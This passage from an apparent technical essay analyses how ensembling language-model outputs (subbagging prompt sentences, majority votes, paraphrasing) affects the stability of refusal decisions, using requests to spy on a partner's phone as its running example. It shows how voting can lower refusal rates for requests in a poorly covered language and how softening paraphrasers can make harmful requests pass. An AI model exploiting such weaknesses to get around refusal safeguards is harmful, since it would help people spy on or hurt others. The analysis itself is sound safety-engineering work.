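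For a message of 20 sentences, two sentences could each still move the probability by more than 0.36, enough to turn a refusal rate of 70% into one below 34%. Keeping only two sentences lowers that figure to 0.12, but two random sentences rarely convey what the user wants. Keeping 19 preserves most of the meaning, but the formula then gives an ε of 1.58, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't move by more than 1. Once someone deletes a sentence, only 19 remain, so there is just one possible bag and nothing to average. Self-consistency keeps the whole prompt every time, so p = 1 and the theorem again guarantees nothing, however many samples the program takes.

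A better proof could not improve these figures much, because Soloff and colleagues constructed a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the bound. Their procedure is easy to translate into a prompt. Suppose three of the 20 sentences look suspicious, and a model refuses whenever it receives at least two of them. Each bag holds ten sentences, so half of all bags lead to a refusal. If any one suspicious sentence is removed, a refusal requires both of the others, which happens in 26% of bags. Removing any one of these three sentences, which make up 15% of the message, therefore moves the average by 0.24. Without further assumptions about the model, the true limit at δ = 0.10 lies between 0.24 and 0.36.

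Real models may do better than the worst case. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, trained classifiers to infer causes of death from interviews with relatives. For a neural network, bags with 95% of the records gave about as much stability as bags with 50%. But the training set had 6,115 records, so even a 95% bag left out about 300, and a 20-sentence message has far less redundancy. A developer could also measure the influence of each sentence in a message by deleting the sentences one at a time and estimating the refusal rate for each version.

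Barber and Samworth also have a result for users who leave out more than one sentence. The program makes a random number of deletions, λ on average, each removing the kind of material a user might omit. One more omission then barely changes the mix of prompts, and the mean squared change in the output is at most 1/λ. With λ = 10, the typical change is at most about 0.32, but if each omission removes 5% of the message, the program must delete up to half of it. The result also assumes that what users omit does not depend on what they wrote, so the guarantee is weaker when someone deliberately hides an incriminating detail.

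### How many runs does it take?

Theorem 8 describes an average over every possible bag, and a 500-part prompt has far too many bags to run. Soloff and colleagues' Theorem 9 covers a finite number of runs, B. If the full average is (ε, δ)-stable, then

B ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(4/δ)

runs are enough for (2ε, 2δ)-stability. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 876 model calls for a single decision, and the guarantee doubles to (0.2, 0.1). The 20-sentence message fares worse. With 100 runs, random error can add 0.27 to the ε of 0.36, for a total of 0.63. That is more than the 0.5 by which any sentence could move the full average.

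These are worst-case figures. The standard error of an average over 100 runs is at most 0.05, which is adequate for many purposes. A developer may care only about getting the same result twice from the same prompt, which is a separate property. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that, with enough bags, any procedure with bounded outputs gives nearly the same average across random seeds. By a normal approximation, about 200 runs per average keep two repetitions within 0.1 of each other 95% of the time. More runs always reduce this variation, but they cannot reduce a sentence's influence below the level set by the full average.

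### When one sentence decides the answer

The theorem limits how many parts can have a large influence, but a single part still can. Suppose a user writes 20 sentences asking how to read the messages on a phone, and reveals only in the twelfth that the phone belongs to a partner who hasn't agreed. The model refuses if it receives that sentence and answers if it doesn't. When the program keeps half of the sentences in each bag, half of the bags contain the twelfth, so the average refusal probability is 0.5. Removing that sentence from the original message lowers the average to 0.

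Soloff and colleagues' Theorem 14 shows that removing a single item can never move the average by more than p, because only the bags that include the item can be affected. The theorem also shows that no smaller limit holds for every procedure, so a designer who wants a low worst-case limit must use small bags.

In this example the twelfth sentence ought to change the answer, but subbagging has weakened its influence. Given the full message, the model refuses every time. After subbagging, its refusal probability is 0.5. If each bag has only two sentences, the probability is 0.1, so the combined system would usually give the instructions, which fails even the test that the modal answer should stay the same. An innocent user can be wrongly refused in the same way if the program deletes the sentence explaining that the phone is the user's own.

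Statisticians have seen the same effect with data. Edelhertz and colleagues draw on Grandvalet's argument that bagging evens out the influence of individual records. This usually improves accuracy, because influential records tend to be outliers, but it can make predictions worse when the influential records are the informative ones. In a request to an assistant, the most influential sentence is often the one that explains what the user intends to do.

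A worst-case limit can still protect a decision if the average favors one answer strongly enough. In Xue and colleagues' method, each feature has probability λ of being kept, and masking one more feature moves the average by at most λ. Deleting r features therefore can't change the leading answer if r is less than the gap between the top two probabilities divided by 2λ. If the average probability is 0.9 for refusing and 0.1 for answering, and λ is 0.25, the limit is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so no single deletion can overturn the refusal. But to reach 0.9, the model must refuse when it sees almost any quarter of the message. It might do so if nearly every sentence mentioned spying, but not if only one sentence revealed the purpose.

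### Removing features instead of records

The sentences of a prompt are less like the records in a data set than like the features of a single record. A feature is one measurement of each case, such as blood pressure in a table of patients. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, studied what happens when each predictor in an ensemble receives only s of the d available features. They measured the average squared change in the prediction after the removal of one feature. For outputs between 0 and 1, their bound on this quantity is

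(1 / (4(d − 1))) · s/(d − s)

This is the subbagging formula with features in place of records, so the argument works for the parts of a case as well as for a collection of cases. That doesn't make the guarantee stronger for a 20-sentence message.

Each of Ma and Sun's predictors trains on the features it will later use, so a predictor trained without blood pressure can learn to rely on weight and age. A language model with fixed weights can't adjust in this way. If the program deletes "this is my own phone", the model judges a different request. The bound covers any procedure, so it holds in both cases, but the average is more likely to be sensible when the predictors have learned to work without the missing information. In Ma and Sun's experiments with one method of selecting features, smaller subsets improved stability with no apparent loss of accuracy. That result gives little reason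 to expect the same from deleting sentences.

They also analysed methods that draw a new subset of features at every step, as random forests do. Each choice affects the next, so the influence of a missing feature can build up. Their bound grows with the square of the number of steps in the best case and exponentially in others. The influence of missing text might build up in a similar way in a long conversation if a program deleted different material at each turn and fed the replies back into the model.

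As a rule of thumb, Ma and Sun suggest making the number of runs proportional to d(1 − p)/p, where d is the number of features and p is the share kept. A table with 100 features and 100,000 records would need on the order of 100 runs for stability against lost features, compared with 100,000 for lost records. A 20-sentence message would need only about 20 runs by this rule, but the rule leaves out constants. With them included, their bound requires roughly 700 runs before random error falls to the level of the remaining instability.

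### Paraphrases are a different case

Most programs that aggregate a language model's answers paraphrase the query rather than delete parts of it. Theorem 8 does not cover them, because a paraphrase has no separate parts that the program includes or leaves out. Barber and Samworth's framework still provides a bound. Suppose two users word the same request differently, and a program randomly rewrites each version many times. The averaged refusal probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of rewrites. This distance is 0 if both wordings lead to the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions have no rewrites in common.

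Two of the earlier wordings were "How can I read my partner's messages without them knowing?" and "List ways to view my partner's messages without their knowledge." If the rewriter turns them into mixes of paraphrases that overlap by 90%, their average refusal rates can differ by at most 0.1. If it always turns questions into questions and commands into commands, the mixes don't overlap and the bound doesn't limit the difference, so the averages might stay as far apart as the original refusal rates of 0.95 and 0.20. The number of paraphrases matters less than whether the rewriter removes the traces of the original wording. The bound can be very loose, as Barber and Samworth show for subbagging, so a paraphrasing program may be more stable in practice than the bound implies.

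A rewriter that discards more of the original query gives a stronger stability guarantee but risks discarding the meaning. If it turned every query into the same sentence, the answers would be perfectly stable. Barber and Samworth point out that a constant output is always stable, so they want the combined procedure to stay close to the original procedure. They leave open how to measure that trade-off. Both a model that refuses everything and a model that helps every user spy on a partner would satisfy every stability condition in this literature.

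### From a stable probability to a stable decision

Even a very stable probability can produce an unstable decision. Suppose a program refuses whenever the average refusal probability exceeds one half. If deleting a trivial sentence moves the average from 0.52 to 0.48, the program answers instead of refusing. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, trace the problem to the final step, the argmax, which picks the highest-scoring option. Near a tie, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can change which option it picks.

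Their alternative, the inflated argmax, returns several options when their probabilities nearly tie. Let w be the list of probabilities for the options. The rule includes option j if w is within ε of some list in which j beats every other option by at least ε/√2. For any two lists less than ε apart, the rule then returns sets with at least one option in common.

With only two options, the program tolerates changes of up to t in the refusal probability by returning both options whenever that probability is within t/2 of one half. For t = 0.1, averages of 0.52 and 0.48 both give "refuse or answer", while 0.56 gives "refuse" alone. If two averages are less than 0.1 apart, one can never give "refuse" alone while the other gives "answer" alone. With more options, the inflated argmax returns a single answer at least as often as any other rule that has the same guarantee, treats the options alike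 and always includes the most probable one.

The guarantee requires both bagging and the new rule. Soloff and colleagues trained a neural network to sort 60,000 small pictures of clothing into ten types, and compared it with an average over 1,000 networks, each trained on half of the pictures. They then removed training pictures one at a time and checked for contradictory labels on 10,000 test pictures. The last column shows the share of removals that led to a contradiction for the least stable test picture.

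| Method | Correct single label | Average number of labels | Worst-case instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, argmax | 87.9% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 1.000 |
| Subbagging, argmax | 89.3% | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Subbagging, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0.000 |

The combination eliminated contradictions in this test while returning a single label for nearly every picture. With a short prompt, the same protection would require returning both options over a much wider range of averages. With 20 sentences, half of them kept, and δ = 0.10, the program has to tolerate changes of 0.36, so it would return both options for any average between 0.32 and 0.68.

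The program must do something with an undecided result. If it refuses whenever the set includes "refuse", it has only moved the threshold from 0.50 to 0.32, and a small change near 0.32 will flip the decision. It needs a separate response for undecided results, such as asking a clarifying question or referring the user to a person. A user who got a refusal yesterday and a clarifying question today would probably notice the difference, but Soloff and colleagues count only contradictions, so they would treat a change from "refuse" to "refuse or answer" as stable. Edelhertz and colleagues also tried the Jaccard index, which divides the number of options in both sets by the number in at least one, and would score that change as half unstable. The inflated argmax helped much less by this measure.

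Edelhertz and colleagues also found that subbagging can make a stable classifier less stable. When they removed a single training record, subbagging with 500 bags raised one decision tree's average instability from 0.002 to 0.013, because the random choice of bags added noise. Subbagging reduced the same tree's instability from 0.317 to 0.125 when they resampled the entire training set, a much larger disturbance.

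The danger is greater for a prompt, because deleting sentences can also change what the model is judging. If a model refuses a full message 99% of the time but refuses random halves of it only 55% of the time, taking a majority vote over five halves would lead it to answer the request about 41% of the time.

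## What does a majority vote do to a model's dispositions?

A majority vote makes a model's disposition on a query more extreme. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p on each run, and a program counts the refusals in k runs. Let k be odd, so that there are no ties. The runs are independent because each one starts afresh from the same prompt. The system refuses if more than half of the runs are refusals, which happens with probability

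V_k(p) = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over all j greater than k/2

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of k. With five runs and p = 0.8, the chances of exactly three, four and five refusals are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority refuses with probability 0.94, which is higher than the rate for a single run. With p = 0.4, the same three chances are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority refuses with probability 0.32, which is lower than the single-run rate.

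Averaging has no such effect: a system that refuses with a probability equal to the share of refusals still refuses with probability p overall.

Whether a vote raises or lowers the chance of refusal depends only on which side of one half p is. To see why, add two runs to a vote of k. They can change the result only if the first k runs split as evenly as possible and both new runs go to the losing side. Let m = (k + 1)/2 be the smallest possible majority. The new runs turn an answer into a refusal with probability C(k, m) p^(m+1) (1 − p)^m, and a refusal into an answer with probability C(k, m) p^m (1 − p)^(m+1). The difference between the two is

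V_{k+2}(p) − V_k(p) = C(k, m) · [p(1 − p)]^m · (2p − 1)

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) derive an equivalent expression. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except the last is positive, so the sign of the last factor determines the effect of extra runs. They always help when p is above one half, always hurt when it is below, and make no difference when it is exactly one half.

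### Condorcet's jury theorem and its reverse

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) is the optimistic half of this result. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions, which are that voters choose between two options, act independently, are equally competent, and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Repeated runs of a model on one prompt meet the independence and equal competence assumptions better than most human juries could. But nothing ensures that each run is more likely to be right than wrong, and if each is more likely to be wrong, the majority of a large number of runs is almost certain to be wrong.

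Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, prove a version of the reverse theorem that covers any number of possible answers. If a model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches zero as the number of runs grows. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the wrong answer eventually stays ahead of the right one.

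The theorem came from an experiment in which voting stopped helping. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a majority vote over as many as 30 solutions decided each answer. Average accuracy rose at first but fell once the vote included more than about 15 solutions. On Problems 1 and 5, accuracy rose and then levelled off. On Problem 3 it fell steadily, because the model gave the wrong answer, 2, more often than the correct answer, 4.

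The experiment had only five trials per problem. In a separate comparison, a vote over 15 solutions got Problem 3 right in one trial out of five, no worse than a single solution. The theorem does not depend on these figures, though, and the example shows that a capable model's most common answer can be wrong on a question with a definite solution.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish questions that draw a model towards one plausible mistake from questions that make it guess. Taking many votes can overcome guessing, but it can't correct a mistake that the model tends to repeat.

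The labels therefore matter when a program takes a vote on whether to refuse. Suppose 40% of a model's responses are refusals, 30% are hedged, partial answers and 30% are full answers. A vote over the three labels favours refusing. If the program counts partial and full answers together, 60% of the responses are answers, and a vote over many responses favours answering.

### When the average improves and a subgroup gets worse

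A real set of requests mixes different values of p. Suppose a developer tests 100 harmful requests, 80 in English and 20 in a language that had little coverage in safety training. The model refuses each English request with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.4. The formula gives these refusal rates for the made-up example:

| Runs per request | English (80 requests) | Other language (20 requests) | All 100 requests |
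|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 84.0% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 17.4% | 83.4% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 80.4% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

In the other language, the refusal rate falls each time the number of runs increases. At 11 runs, the system gives about 15 harmful answers to the 20 requests in that language, compared with 12 when it runs each request once. A developer who looked only at the last column would miss this, see a clear improvement from voting, and choose 11 or 13 runs.

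The overall refusal rate rises and then falls because the gains in English shrink faster than the losses in the other language. The factor p(1 − p) in the formula above is 0.16 for the English requests and 0.24 for the others. Once k is large, each extra pair of runs adds about 36% less to the English refusal rate than the previous pair did, while the loss in the other language shrinks by only about 4% per pair. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs in a two-group mixture gives about 12 here.

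They found the same pattern in practice with GPT-3.5. On 500 fact-checking questions with four possible verdicts, the accuracy of a majority vote rose and then fell as the number of runs increased from 2 to 1,000. On one of the easier questions, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. On a harder one, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a majority vote over many runs always got it wrong.

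Voting may still be worthwhile in the made-up example, since 11 runs reduce the total number of harmful answers from 28 to 16, assuming the mix of requests stays the same. But if people who want harmful answers learn that the other language works, more requests will come in the language where voting increases harmful answers. A developer can check for such groups by running each test request many times and counting, for each language or topic, how many requests the model refuses less than half the time. Unlike the overall refusal rate, this count shows how many requests a large vote will fail to refuse.

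### Correlation and the limit on averaging

The same problem appears in statistics as correlation between votes. Repeated runs on a known prompt are independent, but if a tester picks a request at random and the first run is a refusal, the second probably will be too. Let σ² be the variance of a single vote and ρ the correlation between two votes on the same randomly chosen request. The sum of k votes has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ², and dividing by k² gives the variance of their mean:

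Var(mean) = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

More runs shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

Differences between the five wordings of the request about a partner's messages account for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.16, so ρ = 0.09/0.16 = 0.56. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the effective number of votes as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as k grows. Here this limit is 1.8, so a thousand samples of one wording reduce the variance less than two runs on independently chosen wordings would.

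This limit applies to the variance of the mean, not to the chance of a wrong majority. *Odds Law* also proves that, as the number of votes grows, that chance approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is wrong more than half the time. For the five wordings, that share is one in five. If the model refused the fifth wording 60% of the time instead of 20%, the votes would still be correlated, but a large enough vote would result in refusal for all five wordings.

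When shared influences vary widely, some cases will almost inevitably fall on the wrong side of one half. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each vote as depending on a score that is partly shared between voters, with normally distributed shared and individual parts. If p is the average accuracy of one vote and ρ is now the correlation between the scores, the error of an infinitely large majority is

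Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the formula gives an error of 14%, compared with 20% for a single vote.

Using several different models may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the majority vote of three models was correct on 59.9% of stock predictions, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

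### How many runs does it take to find the modal answer?

In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) study how to approximate the result of a vote over unlimited runs using little compute. After each run, their program estimates whether the leading answer is the true modal answer. It stops when the evidence is strong enough or when it reaches a maximum number of runs.

They measure the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the votes so far fit the hypothesis that the leading answer is the modal one with how well they fit the hypothesis that it isn't. Because a mathematics problem can have answers that haven't appeared yet, their calculation reserves some probability for them. A simpler version works when there are only two options, "refuse" and "answer". If every value of p is equally likely at the start, the Bayes factor is the odds that p lies on the leading option's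 side of one half. Three refusals give odds of 15 to 1, while three refusals and two answers give only 1.9 to 1. A program with a threshold of 10 would stop in the first case and continue in the second.

An adaptive vote saves many runs on questions where the model is consistent. In tests with GPT-OSS-20B on a set of mathematics problems, an adaptive vote that averaged three runs was as accurate as a fixed vote of ten, and one that averaged about ten runs matched a fixed vote of a hundred. Near-ties still require many runs. If the model refuses a request 80% of the time, seven runs are enough for at least a 95% chance that the majority is a refusal. If it refuses 52% of the time, reaching the same 95% chance takes about 1,700 runs.

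Adaptive stopping reaches the model's most common answer sooner, but does not correct that answer if it is wrong. Komiyama and colleagues estimated that a majority vote over unlimited runs of GPT-OSS-20B would get 90% of the problems right on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. On the rest, extra runs would only make a wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

### Which senses of "unchanged" survive a vote?

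A majority vote over samples of the original prompt doesn't change the model's weights or its most common answer, but it does change how often users get each answer. Even if the model leans only modestly to one side, a vote can give nearly everyone that side of the argument. Suppose a model argues for legalising euthanasia in 60% of its runs and against it in 40%. With single runs, 40% of users get the case against. With a vote over 25 runs, about 15% do, and with 101 runs, about 2%.

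Voting can also make a system more sensitive to wording near a tie, where the inflated argmax would return both options. If a small change to a prompt lowers the chance of refusal on one run from 0.52 to 0.48, it lowers the chance of refusal by majority vote over 101 runs from about 0.66 to about 0.34. Voting makes the system's answers to each prompt more consistent across repeated runs, but it increases the difference between the two prompts.

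One way to keep the minority view is to show users how the votes split. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a majority decision reduces the panel's answers to a single bit and discards information that could help users. In their example, 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the split is 8 to 6.

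The lower figure follows from the odds in favour of the majority, which are (0.7/0.3)² for a lead of two votes. These odds depend on the lead, not the size of the panel, so an 8–6 split is as informative as two advisers who agree. This calculation assumes that a single run is right 70% of the time on every question. If a tester doesn't know this rate, a narrow split among many runs is also a sign that the rate is close to one half on that question, so the majority deserves even less trust.

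Users will often see splits if a system displays them. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost never wrong. Users might then distrust a decision that deserves their confidence. They might also trust a unanimous panel too much, since it looks the same whether all the advisers are right or all are wrong.

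A vote over perturbations of a prompt can overturn the answer the model gives most often to the prompt the user typed. For the fifth wording of the request about a partner's messages, a vote over five answers to that wording produces a refusal only 6% of the time, while a vote over one answer to each of the five wordings produces a refusal 99% of the time.

The reversal can also go the wrong way. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time because it includes the words "without them knowing". A paraphrasing program drops those words from four rewrites, and the model refuses each rewrite only 30% of the time. A vote over one run of the original and one of each rewrite leads to a refusal only 32% of the time, whereas sampling the original prompt alone would have kept the refusal.

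With three or more possible answers, pooling different versions can even select an answer that isn't the most common answer from any of them. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (Zhang and Amini, 2026) gives an example with two models and one contest problem. Gemma 3 12B's most common answer was 1225 and Llama 4 Maverick's was 810, both wrong. The correct answer, 294, was the second most common for each model and came first when the two models' answers were pooled with equal weight.

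The same arithmetic applies to two wordings of one prompt. Suppose one wording gives 50% full answers, 40% partial answers and 10% refusals, and the other gives 10% full answers, 40% partial answers and 50% refusals. Pooled equally, they give 30% full answers, 40% partial answers and 30% refusals. A large vote then returns a partial answer, although that isn't the model's most common response to either wording. The partial answer may be a sensible compromise, as it was for the contest problem, but calling it the model's stable answer assumes that the average over wordings represents the model's values better than any single wording does.

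### Voting on several judgments at once

An assistant's decision usually depends on other judgments, and a program might try to stabilise each of them with a separate vote. The resulting set of judgments can be inconsistent even if every run was consistent. Suppose a model should refuse to help someone get into a phone if the phone belongs to their partner and the access is secret, and should help otherwise. Three runs interpret an ambiguous message differently:

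| | Partner's phone? | Secret access? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | yes | no | no |
| Run 2 | no | yes | no |
| Run 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each run applies the rule correctly, but the majority result breaks it because it describes secret access to a partner's phone and then recommends helping. Runs 1 and 3 form the majority on the first question and runs 2 and 3 form it on the second, so only run 3 accepts both.

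List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Their main example, taken from legal scholarship, is a court of three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and so whether the defendant is liable. The problem extends beyond majority rule. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all voters alike, treat all propositions alike, and still guarantee a complete and consistent result.

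More runs may make the contradiction almost certain. Suppose a model refuses exactly when it judges both that the phone is the partner's and that the access is secret. If it makes each judgment independently in 70% of runs, it makes both, and therefore refuses, in 49% of runs. With enough runs, separate majority votes on the two judgments and on whether to refuse will almost always return "yes", "yes" and "do not refuse".

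Averaging numerical estimates can fail in a similar way, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains for panels of experts. Suppose three runs estimate the probability of harm as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and its severity as 9, 5 and 1. Each run multiplies the two, which gives expected harms of 0.9, 2.5 and 0.9, with an average of about 1.4. But multiplying the average probability, 0.5, by the average severity, 5, gives 2.5.

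A developer can restore consistency by giving up the equal treatment of propositions. The program could take a vote on the two facts about the phone and derive the decision from them, which in the example leads to a refusal. Or it could take a vote only on whether to refuse and use the explanation from one of the runs on the winning side, which leads it to help. Both methods are consistent and use the same three runs, so the choice between them decides whether the user gets help. List and Pettit describe this as a choice between responding to individual votes on every question and keeping the collective view rational. A developer who wants the system's stated reasons to match its actions has to make that choice before voting begins.

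### Refusing on fewer than half of the votes

Some developers may want a system to refuse even when most runs produce answers, since a harmful answer can do more damage than a needless refusal. They could make it refuse if at least two of five runs produce refusals. The table compares that rule with a simple majority and with a rule that requires two refusals out of twenty runs.

| Chance of refusal on one run | At least 3 of 5 | At least 2 of 5 | At least 2 of 20 |
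|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 26.3% | 93.1% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 66.3% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

The two-of-five rule would help with the 20 requests in the less protected language, whose refusal rate would rise from 40% to 66% instead of falling to 32%. But it would also affect innocent requests that look suspicious, such as a question about recovering deleted messages from one's own phone. If the model refuses such a question 40% of the time, the rule would deny help to two users in three. Compared with a single run, the rule makes refusal more likely for any request that the model refuses more than about 13% of the time, and slightly less likely for the rest.

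This changes the policy, because the system now usually refuses requests that the model usually answers. A majority vote makes the model's leaning more reliable, while a lower threshold replaces that leaning with the developer's view about which error is worse. The policy can also shift by accident when the number of runs changes. If an engineer goes from five runs to twenty and leaves the threshold at two refusals, the system will refuse over a quarter of the requests that the model refuses 5% of the time on a single run.

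A threshold other than a majority may well be better. Li and Hai show that when a panel votes to approve or reject a proposal, the best number of approvals to require rises as wrongful approvals become more harmful. They tested this with 28 models on four tasks, including code review and fact-checking. Compared with always using a majority, setting the threshold according to the harm of wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Also accounting for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77.

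Each of these tasks had a known right answer and a stated penalty for each kind of error. To set a refusal threshold in the same way, a developer would have to estimate how many requests are harmful and decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer. Repeated runs of the model cannot determine what that number should be.

Another option is to require a large majority for either decision and treat anything less as undecided. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested this with 50 runs of Llama 3 70B on multiplication problems. As they raised the required level of agreement, the share of correct answers rose from 61% to 88%, but the system answered fewer questions.

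If the system needed four votes out of five to either answer or refuse a request, it would give harmful answers to 34% of requests in the less protected language, down from 68% under a simple majority. Another 58% would be undecided, and the system could ask those users what they intend to do. With many more runs and the same four-fifths requirement, almost all requests in that language would be undecided.

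## Which versions of a query should be aggregated, and how are the answers combined?

Besides setting how many votes a refusal needs, the developer has to choose which versions of the request to include, and that choice alone can decide the outcome. Suppose a model blames the narrator of a dispute in 70% of runs when the story is in the first person, and in 20% when it is in the third person. A majority vote over many runs blames the narrator if more than 60% of the versions are in the first person and clears them if fewer are, even though the model is the same. By choosing the mix, the developer decides which queries count as the same question, and the vote gives a stable answer to that collection of queries.

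Some perturbations are easy to defend. *REQUAL-LM* (Ebrahimi, Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2024) asked models to select people from a list and found that names near the top were more likely to be chosen. It shuffled the list before each call. Shuffling didn't change the question, because the order carried no information about the candidates, whereas a paraphrase might change it.

### Paraphrases, typing errors and repeated samples

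Kozodoi and colleagues compared several kinds of perturbation using the same number of answers for each. One method paraphrased the question, another altered each word with a probability of 5%, and self-consistency repeated the original wording. They gave Claude 4.5 Haiku 400 questions from each of six test sets, covering general knowledge in English and in 14 other languages, questions about images, expert-level problems, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews. They combined two, four or six answers by majority vote.

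| Method | Gain over one call, in percentage points | 95% interval | Questions on which the answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.79 | 0.88 to 2.71 | 27.4% |
| Typing errors | 1.25 | 0.25 to 2.21 | 37.8% |
| Self-consistency | 0.92 | 0.04 to 1.79 | 22.8% |

Paraphrasing beat self-consistency on five of the six test sets. Adding typing errors caused the most disagreement but helped less than paraphrasing. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that a paraphrase can bring out a different plausible reading of a question, while corrupted text often causes mistakes. On the image questions, altering both the text and the image gave 65.1% accuracy, worse than the 66.1% from a single call.

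The paper's worked example is an economics question consisting only of the words "Tariffs and quotas" and four possible endings. Haiku chose the wrong ending, D, but chose the right one, C, when a paraphrase asked about the effect on domestic sales. The paper reports a three-to-two vote for C, but it describes three answers of D and two of C. The example shows that rewording a question can bring out the right reading, but a majority vote on those answers would have kept the wrong ending.

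Paraphrasing needs one extra call, in which the model writes all the paraphrases, but it still gained about 1.5 times as much accuracy per extra dollar as self-consistency. Kozodoi and colleagues concede that a gain of one or two points may not justify paying two to six times as much. The gain was smaller in stronger models. On the multilingual test, it was 2.75 points for Haiku, 2.00 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.25 for Claude 4.5 Opus, and typing errors lowered Opus's accuracy.

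All six test sets have an answer key, so applying these results to values is an inference. Moral questions have no key to show whether the paraphrases moved the model towards a better answer. The paraphraser also had instructions to preserve the correct answer and copy any answer options exactly. The four endings kept the tariffs question on its subject however the paraphraser worded it, but people asking for advice rarely supply a list of options. The finding most likely to carry over to values is that a perturbation isn't better just because it produces more disagreement.

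### When a paraphrase changes the request

A paraphraser can remove a detail that matters morally. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) describes a step that deletes demographic terms so that a model treats users alike, for example by replacing "Jewish physicist" with "physicist". Suppose a manager asks whether it is fair to make the only Muslim on a team work on Eid. Without the religious terms, the question becomes whether it is fair to make an employee work on a holiday. A model might answer every version of that question the same way, since someone usually has to work on holidays, but this very stable answer would not address the manager's original question.

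A model can give the same answer to two wordings because it missed the difference between them, so checking whether its answer changes may not reveal that a rewording changed the meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, altered a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed. In one scenario, about a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners", they changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all the scenarios, the average shift was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for the model. Some of the altered scenarios were deliberately absurd, and newer models may detect more of the changes.

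Paraphrasers can also soften a request. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences containing slurs, slang and obscenities, with no instruction to tone them down. Ten people with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. Of the sentences they rated derogatory, 58.9% became polite or informal, and only 15.6% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo. The model refused just 232 of about 70,000 paraphrases, so a program would seldom get any warning that a request had been softened.

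Suppose a user wants help writing a message that will make a former partner feel worthless, and the paraphraser sometimes turns this into a request for "an honest message about how I feel". A model refuses faithful paraphrases 90% of the time and softened ones 20% of the time. If the paraphraser softens a share *s* of the versions, the average chance of refusal is

0.9 − 0.7*s*

This falls below one half once *s* exceeds 57%. If a paraphraser softened harmful requests as often as GPT-4o-mini softened derogatory sentences, a vote over many paraphrases would therefore favor helping with the message. The real rate could be much lower, since rude wording is different from a harmful aim. Softening can also improve the result when a model would refuse a harmless request only because the user swore.

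A paraphraser may add its own slant, and a vote would count the answer to the slanted version as much as any other. Zhong and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-13B to rewrite a question about someone's income as if a person of a given race and sex had asked it. For a Black woman, the model began with "Hey girl", wrote "edumacation" for education, and appended a refusal to use stereotypes. Given this version, a second model predicted the wrong income bracket, though it had been right when the imagined speaker was a white man. Zhong and colleagues present this as a change of style with the facts held constant. But the rewrite had added a caricature and a refusal, so the result is weak evidence of how the second model would treat a question that a Black woman had actually written.

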